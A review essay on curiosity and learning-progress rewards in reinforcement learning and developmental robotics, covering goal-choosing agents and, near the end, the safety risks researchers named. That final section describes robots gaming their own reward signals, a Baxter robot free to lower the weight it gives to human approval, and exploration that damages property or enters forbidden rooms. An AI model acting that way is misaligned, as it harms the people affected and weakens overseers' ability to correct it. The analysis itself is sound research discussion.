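Hou and colleagues brought learning progress back to deep RL with one additional network. Their agent has a forward model, which it updates at intervals, and an error model, which learns how large the forward model's errors were before the latest update. The reward, on a logarithmic scale, is

r = expected log error before the update − log error now

If the error model predicts an error of 0.40 and the actual error is now 0.20, the reward is log(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.69. When noise keeps the error at 0.50, the reward averages zero. The error model serves roughly the same purpose as IAC's regions, because it pools experience from similar situations without anyone having to define them. Hou and colleagues also prove that this pooling matters, because comparing the model with a single earlier version can give a negative result even when the agent has learned something.

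The design closely resembles Schmidhuber's confidence module of 1991, but Hou and colleagues call it novel and credit neuroscience. Their inspiration was a 2021 study, co-written by Oudeyer, which found that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore. They cite neither the IAC paper nor Lopes and colleagues, so the idea, which roboticists had already tried on a robot dog, seems to have reached them through experiments on people.

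One of their tests used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and filled the observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent visited.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
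| Disagreement in an ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted variance (Mavor-Parker and colleagues) | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in inverse-model features (Pathak and colleagues) | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least to noise, but it started behind four of the rivals tested here, including two that aren't in the table. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also small, given that its five runs had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, it reached 1,434 with a noisy wall and 1,340 with noise that the agent could switch on, the best result in both cases. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it began to score after about 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million. This earlier start doesn't show that it beats RND overall, because RND's 8,152 points came from a far longer run.

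*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) rewards the difference between the model's current error and the error expected to remain after training. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate this remaining error, which Bhaskara and Wang call the noise floor. They show that both of Schmidhuber's early rewards are special cases. Rewarding error amounts to assuming that the noise floor is zero, and rewarding one-step improvement amounts to estimating it as the error just after a single update.

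The test used a grid of 900 cells. In the learnable half, each cell showed its own fixed pattern of 200 pixels, while in the other half the pixels changed at random on every visit. The model's error on the learnable half was measured after 35,000 steps and averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND applied to the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
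| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 |
| RND applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error minus learned noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error minus true noise floor | 1.74 |

The two RND results fit the explanation above. The method was trapped when its input included the noise and did fairly well when it saw only the agent's position, but someone has to know in advance which input to leave out. One-step progress did worse than random actions, which gives Burda's group some support after the fact. The version they described would have been a poor choice, though because of chance variation rather than the computation it required. Random actions were a strong baseline here because the grid has no walls and an agent moving at random easily reaches the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang did not test averaged progress of the kind IAC uses, and they have not yet tried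 their method on anything larger than this grid.

Other researchers are also moving toward rewarding improvement instead of raw error. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) cites both methods as recent examples of this approach. Amayuelas and colleagues apply the principle to language-model agents and mention the noisy-TV problem as a known difficulty with the older reward. Some approaches don't measure progress. The agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) explores with features learned from the order in which states occur, and it covered an entire 256-by-256 grid despite a noisy region.

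### What a perfect optimiser would choose

All these experiments test both whether a reward favours the right behaviour and whether the agent learns it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) separates the two questions by working out mathematically what an agent would do if it maximised each reward perfectly.

Their agent faces a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, it makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. The display answers button presses with partly random digits and colours, but the agent already knows the rule behind it, so it has nothing to learn from playing. It would hear the alarm either way.

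An agent that maximises prediction error always chooses the display because the display's outputs are surprising. An agent with a version of Bellemare's count-based bonus also chooses it, if the agent adds up its rewards over at least 64 steps, because the display keeps showing it a wider range of observations. An agent that maximises empowerment chooses the display because pressing the buttons changes the digits. More training would not change these choices, since choosing the display maximises each agent's reward.

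A reward for information gain favours inspecting over not inspecting if the agent discounts later rewards or adds them up over a limited time. Without discounting, the two choices tie over unlimited time, because an agent that skips the inspection and hears nothing for long enough becomes almost certain that the alarm will never ring, and so eventually collects the same total. Viteri and colleagues prove that this tie cannot arise when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability. In that case, maximising total information gain never selects a policy that gathers strictly less evidence than another available policy.

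However, rewarding changes in belief can still lead an agent to learn less than it could. In another example, the agent can either learn four facts at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Two of the four measures of belief change they examined favour the second option, because several small changes can add up to more reward than one large change. They also found one case in which an optimal policy for Schmidhuber's compression progress misses available evidence, but it is an open question whether this can still happen when the compressor is given the set of possible worlds.

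## How did agents that choose their own goals reach machine learning?

The curiosity rewards of Bellemare's, Pathak's and Burda's groups depend on what an agent knows. Oudeyer's group in Bordeaux had already begun rewarding competence, with robots that set themselves goals and practised the ones they were getting better at. Deep RL researchers meanwhile trained networks to pursue many goals, because this helped robots learn from rare rewards. Researchers combined the two approaches around 2018, and language models have since given such agents far more goals to choose from.

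### From movements to goals

A robot arm with many joints can put its hand in the same place in countless ways. A robot that is curious about its movements may try hundreds of them, since each is new and has an outcome to learn. In *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) compare this to learning ten ways to push a ball forward instead of learning to push it in ten directions. Their earlier algorithm, R-IAC, had this weakness and also became inefficient once a robot had more than about ten settings to control.

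Baranes and Oudeyer's remedy was goal babbling, in which a robot picks a result and looks for a movement that produces it, rather than picking a movement and observing the result, as in motor babbling. The idea comes from studies of infants, whose early arm movements already seem to aim at something. Matthias Rolf and two colleagues had used goal babbling in 2010 to teach a robot to reach, but the goals lay on a fixed grid and came in a fixed order. Baranes and Oudeyer's algorithm, SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation and Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity), lets the robot find out which goals are worth attempting.

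The designer first gives the robot a task space, the set of results it can aim for, such as all the positions on a table top. The robot picks a goal in this space and tries to reach it using what it learned from earlier attempts, adding small random movements where that knowledge is poor. It stops when it succeeds or runs out of time, and then scores itself:

competence = −(final distance from the goal) / (starting distance from the goal)

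If the hand starts 20 centimetres from the goal and ends 5 centimetres away, the score is −0.25. An attempt that reaches the goal scores 0, and one that ends no closer scores −1.

As in IAC, the algorithm divides a space into regions and tracks progress in each, but here the regions contain goals. The interest of a region depends on the latest ζ attempts there:

interest = |sum of the older half of the scores − sum of the newer half| / ζ

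Suppose ζ is 10 and the robot's scores average −0.8 over the five older attempts and −0.4 over the five newer ones. The sums, −4 and −2, differ by 2, and dividing by ζ gives an interest of 0.2. Every attempt scores −1 in a region the robot cannot reach and 0 in a region it has mastered, so both regions have an interest of 0.

In 70% of cases, the robot picks a region with a probability that rises with the region's interest, then picks a random goal inside it. In 20%, it picks a random goal from the whole task space. In the remaining 10%, it picks a region by interest and practises close to the goal it did worst on there.

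Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the robot also returns to goals it is getting worse at, for instance after part of its body breaks. In one simulated run, this also led the robot to spend an early period almost entirely on positions it could not reach. The first large regions each included a few easy positions at the edge, so each region's average score fell as the robot tried the rest, and the fall counted as interest.

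The robot also learns from its misses. If it aims for one place and arrives at another, it records that it can reach the second place.

### What goal babbling achieved

One test of SAGG-RIAC used a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. For each run, the algorithm set 24 numbers that controlled how far and when each joint swung, let the robot walk for a fixed time, and recorded where it ended up and which way it faced. The task space was more than 25 times larger than the part the robot could reach. After 10,000 runs with SAGG-RIAC, the robot had reached positions up to 7.5 units to the side, compared with 2.5 for the other methods. On 100 separate test goals, SAGG-RIAC was already more accurate than the other methods after 1,000 runs.

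Baranes and Oudeyer used a simulated arm with 15 joints to compare random movements, movements chosen by R-IAC, goals chosen at random and goals chosen by SAGG-RIAC. When the arm could reach almost every goal, both methods that chose goals beat both methods that chose movements, which shows that the advantage came from choosing goals. In this setting, R-IAC, which is driven by curiosity about predictions, did worse than random movements.

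When the task space was about 100 times larger than the reachable area, only SAGG-RIAC still learned efficiently. Choosing goals at random failed because the robot spent most of its time on impossible ones. In task spaces 400 and 900 times larger than the reachable area, random movements did better than both methods. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still has to give the robot at least rough limits on the task space.

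They also ran the algorithm on a real arm with eight joints and cheap motors that missed their settings by about 20%. After 57 goals, the algorithm was choosing goals mostly within the arm's reach. They ran no rival method on the real arm, so the measured advantage comes from simulation.

### Learning from the wrong goal

An ordinary RL policy is trained for a single task, whereas a goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input, so one network can push a box to any point on a table. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the survey that described the two fields as converging, traces the idea to Leslie Kaelbling. In 1993 her program learned to reach several goals from the same experience, using a separate set of estimates for each. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues replaced the separate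 estimates with a single network that could also handle goals it had not been trained on.

Such networks still learned little when success was rare. Engineers usually wrote a reward to guide the robot step by step, but this was difficult. One reward for stacking a brick had five terms that needed careful weighting. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to learn from a signal that shows only whether they have succeeded. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. A standard RL algorithm learns almost nothing from this miss, although the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

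Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) lets an agent learn from episodes in which it missed its goal. The agent gets a reward of −1 for every step on which it has not reached its goal and 0 when it has. After each episode, HER stores every step twice, once with the original goal and once with the episode's final state as the goal. The episode counts as a success under the second goal. This substitution is valid because a goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. HER requires an RL method that can learn from experience gathered while pursuing a different goal.

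Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested HER on a row of switches, which the agent flips one at a time to match a random target pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent acting at random will practically never succeed. They argue that an exploration bonus does not help, because there are too many patterns for the agent to visit, however varied its behaviour. DQN, a standard deep RL method, solved the task with up to 13 switches on its own and up to 50 with HER. With HER, an agent that aims for one pattern but produces another learns how to produce the second, and the network generalises from many such attempts to the patterns it was asked for.

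They then trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box, rewarding it only for success. The resulting policies also worked on a physical robot. For the pick-up task, half of the training episodes had to start with the box already in the gripper.

HER's use of missed goals closely resembles the rule in SAGG-RIAC, but Andrychowicz and colleagues used it to avoid designing rewards by hand. They drew each episode's goal from a fixed range. The robot replayed its experience with other goals but never chose what to attempt.

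### CURIOUS

In *CURIOUS* (2018), Colas, Fournier and colleagues, including Oudeyer, combined the goal-conditioned network and hindsight from deep RL with the choice of goals by learning progress from Oudeyer's robots. They point out that HER and similar methods choose goals at random, which fits the common view that "the agent must comply with the desires of an engineer", whereas their own agent decides what to practise.

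The agent controls a simulated arm facing two cubes. It has four kinds of goal, called modules: reaching a point, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, lifting a cube to a point in the air, and stacking one cube on the other. The researchers could add distracting modules, such as pushing a cube that is out of reach. A single network receives the state of the world, the target and a code for the module.

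In one episode out of ten, the agent tests itself on a random module. Its competence in a module is the share of recent tests it passed, and its learning progress (LP) is the change in that share since the previous batch of tests. It then chooses module i with probability

p(i) = ε / N + (1 − ε) · |LP(i)| / (sum of |LP| over all modules)

where N is the number of modules and ε is the share of random choices. Suppose there are four modules, ε is 0.2, and progress is 0.3 for reaching, 0.1 for pushing and zero for the other two. The agent then chooses reaching 65% of the time, pushing 25%, and lifting and stacking 5% each. The occasional random choices let it notice when lifting becomes learnable.

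The same probabilities determine which stored experiences the network trains on. In hindsight, the agent can change an episode's module as well as its target, so if the arm knocks a cube aside while reaching for a point, the agent can learn about pushing from that episode.

Colas and colleagues report that the agent moved on to harder goals over time and returned to those it was forgetting. When some goals were impossible or its body changed, it coped better than an agent that chose goals at random. But they also cite a 2018 study by Vivek Veeriah and colleagues, which measured learning progress by errors in an agent's estimates of future reward and found no gain over random goals.

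### What counts as autotelic?

In the survey, Colas and colleagues define autotelic agents as agents intrinsically motivated to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals. They define a goal as a pair (z, R). The embedding z is a compact description of the goal, such as a sentence or a target's coordinates, and R is a function that measures whether or how far the agent has achieved the goal. If the goal is to move a cube to a certain spot, z is the spot's coordinates, and R might return 1 when the cube is within a centimetre of it and 0 otherwise.

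This definition excludes Bellemare's and Pathak's agents, which are curious but represent no goals. It also excludes an agent trained with HER in the usual way, because it doesn't choose its own goals. Robots such as Baranes and Oudeyer's are autotelic, but they rely on a stored list of movements and results, which generalises less well than a deep network and cannot easily handle images. Colas and colleagues sort the autotelic agents that use RL by how much each one learns for itself.

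| What the agent learns, besides how to reach goals | What the designers supply | Number of systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often which goals to choose | Goal descriptions and tests of success | 12 | CURIOUS, Go-Explore |
| Also how to describe goals | Tests of success | 9 | RIG, which takes its goals from a learned model of images |
| Also how to recognise success | No ready-made goals or tests | 6 | DIAYN, IMAGINE |

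Only six of the 27 systems learn the whole of what a goal is. One of them, DIAYN, has its roots in empowerment. It gives the agent a random skill number, and a second network tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits. The agent gets a reward when the guess is right, so it learns to do something recognisably different for each number. The quantity it maximises is

I(Z, S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

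where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing the states S, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With eight equally likely skills, H(Z) is 3 bits. If the second network always guesses correctly, nothing remains uncertain and the agent gets the full 3 bits. Colas and colleagues note that papers on such methods rarely mention goals.

Colas and colleagues are generous in what they classify as autotelic. Agent57, an Atari program, chooses before each episode how to weigh the game's reward against an intrinsic one. Its developers did not describe this as choosing a goal, but the survey counts it as one, provided the mechanism that makes the choice is part of the agent. By the same reasoning, many goal-conditioned systems become autotelic if one moves the random goal generator from the environment into the agent. Some systems are in the table only because the survey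 reinterpreted them this way, so the table overstates how many RL researchers had taken up the aims of developmental robotics.

The survey also explains why learning progress is useful for choosing goals. An agent may reach a goal about half the time because it is still learning or because the outcome is random. A popular alternative, practising goals of intermediate difficulty, does not distinguish between these cases. This is the noisy-TV problem with goals in place of predictions, and learning progress avoids it in the same way.

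### Goals in words

It is easy to generate many goals in language, and a language model already contains a good deal of knowledge about which ones make sense. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent for the building game *Minecraft*. The language model GPT-4 proposed each task based on the agent's inventory and completed tasks, then wrote a program to carry it out. Voyager saved the programs that worked as skills for later use. It relied on GPT-4 to choose a suitable next task and did not measure learning progress.

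Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune argued in 2023 that learning progress alone is not enough for choosing an agent's tasks, because an agent can make real progress on endless trivial variations of a task. Their method, OMNI, therefore asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and favours those among the tasks with high learning progress.

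Measuring progress is harder when there are thousands of goals. If an agent regularly tests itself on every goal, the testing soon takes more time than the training. If it records only the goals it happens to practise, it has too few attempts at each. It can also pool similar goals, as CURIOUS does with its modules, but someone has to define the groups. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), Gaven, Carta and colleagues, again including Oudeyer, let a language model learn which goals are similar.

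Their agent is a small language model, with 248 million parameters, that learns by RL in a text world called Little-Zoo. It can grasp things, grow plants and raise animals. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of objects, and there are about 20 million combinations. Raising a lion requires growing plants first, which takes water, so "grow lion" is impossible if there is no water. In the main experiment the agent had 25,000 goals and was not told which kind each one was. About 20,000 were impossible, 4,000 involved grasping, 800 growing plants, 175 raising herbivores and only 25 raising carnivores.

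MAGELLAN estimates progress in three steps. A second copy of the language model reads the goal, and a small network attached to it outputs C(g), the estimated probability that the agent will succeed at goal g. After each batch of episodes, both train on the agent's recent successes and failures. The program also keeps older versions of this estimator, and compares the current one with one from N updates ago:

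learning progress = |C now(g) − C earlier(g)|

If the estimate for "grow lion" with suitable objects has risen from 0.35 to 0.60, the progress is 0.25. The agent picks goals in proportion to their progress, except for a share that it picks at random, which falls from 100% to 20% during training.

The agent does not need to try each goal many times, because every outcome also changes the model's estimates for goals it represents as similar. In 500,000 episodes, an agent could try each of the 25,000 goals only 20 times on average, too few to measure progress on each one separately. The model has to learn from experience which goals are similar. Its initial representation did not group the goals usefully, and keeping the model fixed during training gave poor results.

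Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method that reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category without using expert-defined groups of goals. Agents that picked goals at random, or tracked progress separately for each goal, mastered only some of the categories. An agent that used expert-defined groups learned faster than MAGELLAN. When exploring at random, it first picked one of five groups, so it landed on an impossible goal a fifth of the time, compared with four-fifths for MAGELLAN.

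Gaven and colleagues also checked how well each method predicted the agent's success rate on goals it had never practised. The table shows the average error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
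| Grow carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

A method that keeps separate records assumes zero competence on every new goal. Its perfect score for carnivores is an accident, because the agent trained with it never learned to raise one.

In another test, the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training. When the agent had been making progress on carnivore goals, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar and did about as well as expert groups. This similarity gave MAGELLAN no advantage if the agent had not been making progress on any goals, and the agent then found new learnable goals sooner with expert groups.

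Little-Zoo is deterministic and the agent can observe everything in it, so these experiments did not test whether the method works for goals that depend on chance. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the results to open-ended learning in the real world. Their agent also selects its goals from a list the researchers generated rather than inventing them.

### The missing teacher

MAGELLAN chooses goals by learning progress, as the older programme did, and also keeps the use of absolute value, which brings an agent back to skills it is losing. Its agent has no body and no teacher, though the roboticists had always meant their robots to learn with human help. SAIL had a human "robot-sitter", and *Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space* (2011) combined SAGG-RIAC with human demonstrations, partly because a robot exploring alone gets lost when there are too many possible goals.

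Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, give a further reason for having a teacher. They conclude that an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for ethics or for what people need, would be "useless, perhaps even dangerous". Children learn by direct instruction, by free play, and by guided play, in which an adult steers what the child discovers. Studies of education suggest that guided play works best. Sigaud and colleagues propose agents that still choose their own goals, while a teacher influences which goals they can imagine and which they prefer.

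IMAGINE was an early attempt to build an agent that chooses its own goals. A simulated tutor describes what the agent has just done, for example that it grasped a red rose. The agent learns to recognise when the description is true and adopts it as a goal. It can also swap words between sentences to invent goals that nobody has mentioned. The tutor gives no orders, but influences the agent's goals by choosing what to describe.

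GANGSTR, an agent that arranges five blocks, has a more active tutor. The tutor keeps a map of the arrangements the agent has discovered and suggests one at the edge of the map. If the agent succeeds, the tutor suggests another that takes one more block move to reach. The agent remembers both and can practise them later. The researchers varied the share of episodes with a tutor from none to all, and a moderate share worked best.

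This result supports guided play only in a narrow sense, because the tutor was a program with a complete map of the possible arrangements. A human teacher would have to guess what the agent knows. The agent also pursued every suggestion immediately, so the tutor's goals never conflicted with its own. Sigaud and colleagues think a realistic agent should weigh the tutor's goal against its own, which would make some agents more teachable than others, as with children. They do not say how much weight the teacher's goal should get when it matters that the agent obeys.

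Language models have partly taken over the role of the human teacher. OMNI uses one to predict what people would find interesting, so human preferences influence the choice of goals without anyone having to supervise the agent. But the model's predictions reflect what people have written in general, whereas SAIL's robot-sitter could press the "bad" button when the robot did something wrong.

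## Which dangers did developmental roboticists name?

In their main papers before the 2020s, developmental roboticists discussed at length how curiosity can waste a robot's time, but only briefly how it can do harm. Their plainest warning of harm is half a sentence from 2007, and a 2013 chapter on motivation and reinforcement learning adds one paragraph on the subject. In the 2020s, researchers in Spain and Italy began working on how to keep self-directed robots doing what people want.

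### A robot that runs into walls

Oudeyer and colleagues gave their 2007 warning as part of an argument about wasted effort. They used the example of the robot that keeps driving into a wall to explain why a robot should not simply seek the largest prediction error. Outside the laboratory, they wrote, such robots will get stuck in behaviours that "do not lead to development and that can sometimes even be dangerous".

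They do not say whether the danger is to the robot, the wall or someone standing nearby. Their main complaint is that the robot stops learning, so they are arguing mainly for efficient learning and mention safety only in passing. A footnote adds that they are considering only the drive for novelty, and that some of the robots in question also have competing drives or respond to rewards from people. SAIL's "bad" button was a reward of this kind. The footnote is meant to be fair to other researchers' robots and does not propose such drives as a protection.

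Their remedy, a reward for learning progress, would make the robot lose interest in the wall, but only after many collisions. With the typical settings of Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a robot must visit a region about 40 times to make one full comparison of its errors there. This is harmless when a robot dog is biting a toy, but 40 collisions at speed could wreck a heavier machine.

The remedy also fails when the harmful behaviour is learnable, because rewarding learning progress only steers a robot away from activities that teach it nothing. Suppose a robot drops cups and gradually learns to predict which ones will break. Its prediction error falls, so it earns a reward for dropping cups until its predictions stop improving.

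### Easy things first

Children learn to roll over before they crawl, and to crawl and sit before they stand. In 2007 Oudeyer and colleagues recommended a developmental order for robots too, because it can make a task much easier to learn. Starting with small, slow movements would also help protect a robot's motors and surroundings, but that was not the reason they gave.

Developmental roboticists objected only to engineers writing the sequence of learning tasks by hand. A robot that learns throughout its life might need thousands of skills, and an engineer would have to design a series of easier versions of each skill, with a separate reward for each version. Engineers are also bad at guessing what will be easy for a robot. Curiosity was meant to produce the sequence automatically.

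A robot that begins with whatever it can learn fastest may learn harmful actions before safe ones. For example, knocking a glass off a table is easier than pouring water into it. The robot dog on the play mat could do little damage of this kind, because it could not walk and its toys were meant to be bitten and hit. The experiment therefore could not show whether curiosity would be safe in an ordinary room.

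Oudeyer and colleagues also admired children's independence. They wrote that adults help by arranging a child's surroundings, but children decide what interests them. An infant will often ignore the toy an adult has chosen and have more fun with magazines, keys or flowers. The researchers wanted robots to have the same freedom. A parent would probably also worry that the infant might swallow something, but the passage is about how much a child learns from choosing its own activities.

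### Costs, wear and survival

Machine-learning researchers had already considered the downsides of exploration. In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, presented at NIPS in 1991, Thrun and Moller pointed out that random exploration may be a bad idea when "negative experiences" carry a cost. Their agent learns a "competence map", which predicts how accurate its controller will be in each situation. It uses the map to find regions worth exploring, and switches between exploring and exploiting what it knows based on the expected costs and gain in knowledge. They demonstrated this on a simple robot navigation task.

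This is closer to a safety method than the remark about the wall, because a possible loss can outweigh curiosity. But it protects only against losses that the agent can predict and that somebody has given a penalty. Oudeyer and colleagues knew Thrun's work on artificial curiosity but placed it outside developmental robotics, because he wanted to speed up learning, not to make a machine develop in stages.

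In 2017, Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues described exploration in RL as "intrinsically risky" and often damaging to physical systems. Falls by their two-legged walking robot, Leo, damaged the whole machine, and its gearboxes wore out because the gears have some slack and strike each other when they re-engage. The researchers compared several exploration techniques with this damage in mind. This is a safety argument, at least for the robot, but it comes from robot control and not from the study of development.

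A robot can also have drives that compete with curiosity. Barto describes a common design in which the robot monitors its power, fuel or temperature and acts when one of them crosses a threshold. It receives a reward for bringing the variable back into range. Such drives keep the robot running and may stop it from draining its battery by exploring. They don't protect a vase or a bystander unless the designer adds a variable for these too.

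Curiosity may outweigh even a strong signal of harm. Barto mentions that rats will endure the pain of crossing an electrified grid to explore somewhere new. He uses the finding to show that hunger, pain and similar drives cannot explain all behaviour, and draws no lesson for robots from it. But it is a reason to doubt that adding a pain signal to a curious robot would be enough to keep it from harm. The designer would also have to decide how much pain should outweigh how much novelty.

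### Barto's answer to science fiction

In the conclusion of his chapter, finished in 2012, Barto writes that intrinsic motivation in machines may remind readers of science fiction's warnings about truly autonomous robots. He answers that autonomy is coming anyway, and that the greater danger is autonomy without competence. Automated systems are taking on roles in which nobody can simply unplug them. Society already depends on systems such as the power grid, which he considers essentially autonomous but seriously lacking in competence. He suggests that machines that build up broad skills in their idle time might prevent catastrophic breakdowns.

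This is a safety argument for curiosity. It is convincing about accidents caused by a machine's inability to cope with an unfamiliar situation, but it doesn't address a machine that copes very well while doing something nobody wanted. A robot that has taught itself to open every kind of door is more useful in a fire but also harder to keep out of a room. Barto's only reply is that the motivations should be "carefully crafted to embody desirable standards". He does not say which standards or how to build them in.

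Elsewhere in the chapter he gives a more exact account of how a designer might choose a reward. With Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis, he had separated two things that RL researchers usually treat as one. The reward function is what the agent learns from, and the fitness function is how an outside judge scores the agent's whole life. They searched for a good reward function in four steps:

1. Choose a candidate reward function.
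2. Let simulated agents learn from it in several different environments.
3. Score the agents with the fitness function.
4. Repeat with other candidates and keep the one with the highest score.

A reward function can score higher if it rewards exploration and play as well as meeting basic needs. Barto thinks evolution gave animals curiosity in this way. Play helps an animal less directly than food does, through a longer and less certain chain of causes.

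The best reward to give a robot may therefore differ from what its designer ultimately wants. The choice of reward is also only as good as the environments used in the search. If none of those environments contained anything fragile, a reward for dropping things might do very well. Barto, writing about performance, draws the milder conclusion that the best reward functions will depend on the tasks at which the agent should excel, and that no single principle is likely to cover all of intrinsic motivation.

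Barto also makes a passing remark that bears on safety. He says the source of the reward should lie outside the component that learns, so that the learner "cannot exert complete control" over it. A learner with complete control could give itself the maximum reward and do nothing else. Yet Barto welcomes rewards that depend on the robot's memories, beliefs and even its current policy, which give the learner partial control. Oudeyer and Kaplan's imaginary robot exploited this kind of control when it earned false progress by opening and closing its eyes. The two researchers treated this as an error in measuring progress and corrected the measurement.

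### What nobody worked out before the 2020s

These warnings are short, and the white paper of 2000 and Schmidhuber's 2005 paper contain none. None of these texts works through a case in which a curious robot injures a person, invades someone's privacy or destroys property. None discusses what the robot should do when a goal it has set itself conflicts with its owner's wishes, or whether the robot would let its owner interrupt or correct it. Barto's phrase about science fiction could cover all of this, but he does not elaborate. The omission is understandable because the field's robots stayed on play mats or moved one arm at a time, with a researcher nearby who could switch them off.

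The roboticists Romero, Bellas and Duro observed in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose* (2021) that most research on motivation had compared different drives or their mathematics. They found that "very little work" had gone into designing a robot's motivations so that the robot serves a particular purpose in situations its designer did not foresee.

Their robot, a two-armed Baxter, had two kinds of drives. Cognitive drives led it to explore and learn. Operational drives covered its survival and purpose, and there were three of them, for energy, for assembling parts, and for the approval of a human supervisor, who made a gesture when satisfied. The researchers linked the energy drive to a light sensor because the robot's cameras need light. Each drive had a weight, and the three operational weights started at 0.5. Every 500 time steps the robot could try new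 weights, and it kept them if they satisfied its drives better overall. In the first half of the 20,000-step experiment, the robot only had to assemble parts, and in the second half it also had to show them to the supervisor.

The robot adapted its weights to the change, and the researchers concluded that the order of the weights matters more than their size. They wanted a robot that stays useful when its task changes. The method has an obvious safety weakness, because the robot can lower the weight it gives to human approval whenever this improves its overall score, and the published procedure sets no minimum for that weight.

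### Purposes, desires and goals

Duro then joined Gianluca Baldassarre in Rome and four others to develop a general theory. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) begin by complaining that robots driven by intrinsic motivation learn inefficiently because they "get hooked on any possible experience deemed interesting". In a bare laboratory, what they learn will probably match what a user later asks for. A real home offers endless things to learn, so the robot may learn a little about everything and not enough about anything its owner needs.

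They also object that a robot exploring a home might search inside a personal bag, break fragile objects while handling them, or enter a forbidden room, and they connect these examples to the alignment problem. The examples are modest, but unlike the remark about the wall, they describe exploration itself harming people's interests.

The usual way of judging such robots helps to explain why this took so long. Baldassarre and colleagues describe two phases. In the intrinsic phase the robot explores freely. In the extrinsic phase it receives goals drawn at random from everything that is possible in that environment. Its quality is

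quality = average over goals g of the expected reward R(g)

The formula counts only performance on the tasks that follow exploration, so damage during exploration lowers the score only if it makes the robot worse at those tasks. A robot that breaks ten glasses while exploring and then carries the eleventh safely gets full marks for carrying glasses.

The new theory adds a purpose, which is whatever the designer or user wants the robot to achieve, learn or avoid. It has three levels. The first is the person's purpose, such as having fruit sorted into containers. The second is the robot's internal version of that purpose, which the 2024 text calls a desire and an April 2025 revision mostly calls a robot purpose. Both are general. The third level is the concrete goals they correspond to in a particular place, such as having bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case.

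A robot's desires are either needs, which the designer builds in, or missions, which the robot learns from a user. Keeping the battery charged and avoiding obstacles are needs. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest building in ethical constraints as high-priority needs.

They identify four problems for a single robot and a fifth for robots that have to work together for one purpose. The table applies the first four to a robot that is supposed to dust a room without breaking anything.

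| Problem | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the robot's desire match the person's purpose? | It protects vases but bends a pair of glasses |
| Grounding | Which states in this place satisfy the desire? | It has to find out which of these objects are fragile |
| Attention and exploration | What should it look at and practise? | It tries its grip on plastic cups first |
| Arbitration | Which desire comes first? | It could dust faster by risking a vase |

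### What the theory defines, and what it leaves open

Baldassarre and colleagues define a purpose by giving each relevant state of affairs a utility, a number for how desirable it is. If the purpose is to have apples in a basket on the table, the utility might rise with the number of apples and fall with the basket's distance from the table. States to avoid have negative utilities.

A mission takes its utilities from the person's purpose. For each state m that the robot can represent, an alignment function f picks out the matching state in the person's terms, and then

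utility of m for the robot = utility of f(m) for the person

If the person values three apples in the basket at 0.9, the robot does too. Because the robot and the person perceive the room differently, the definition also refers to the room's physical state. A desire is aligned with a purpose if both correspond to the same physical states in every environment. If the robot's camera cannot distinguish the fruit basket from the waste basket, the two sets of states differ and the robot is misaligned, however well it understands the instruction. A partial match may still be useful, and Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that researchers could develop a way to measure the overlap.

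This makes clear what alignment would mean for such a robot, but not how to achieve it, which depends entirely on learning the function f correctly. The April 2025 revision contains definitions of alignment but no theorem about when a robot will reach it.

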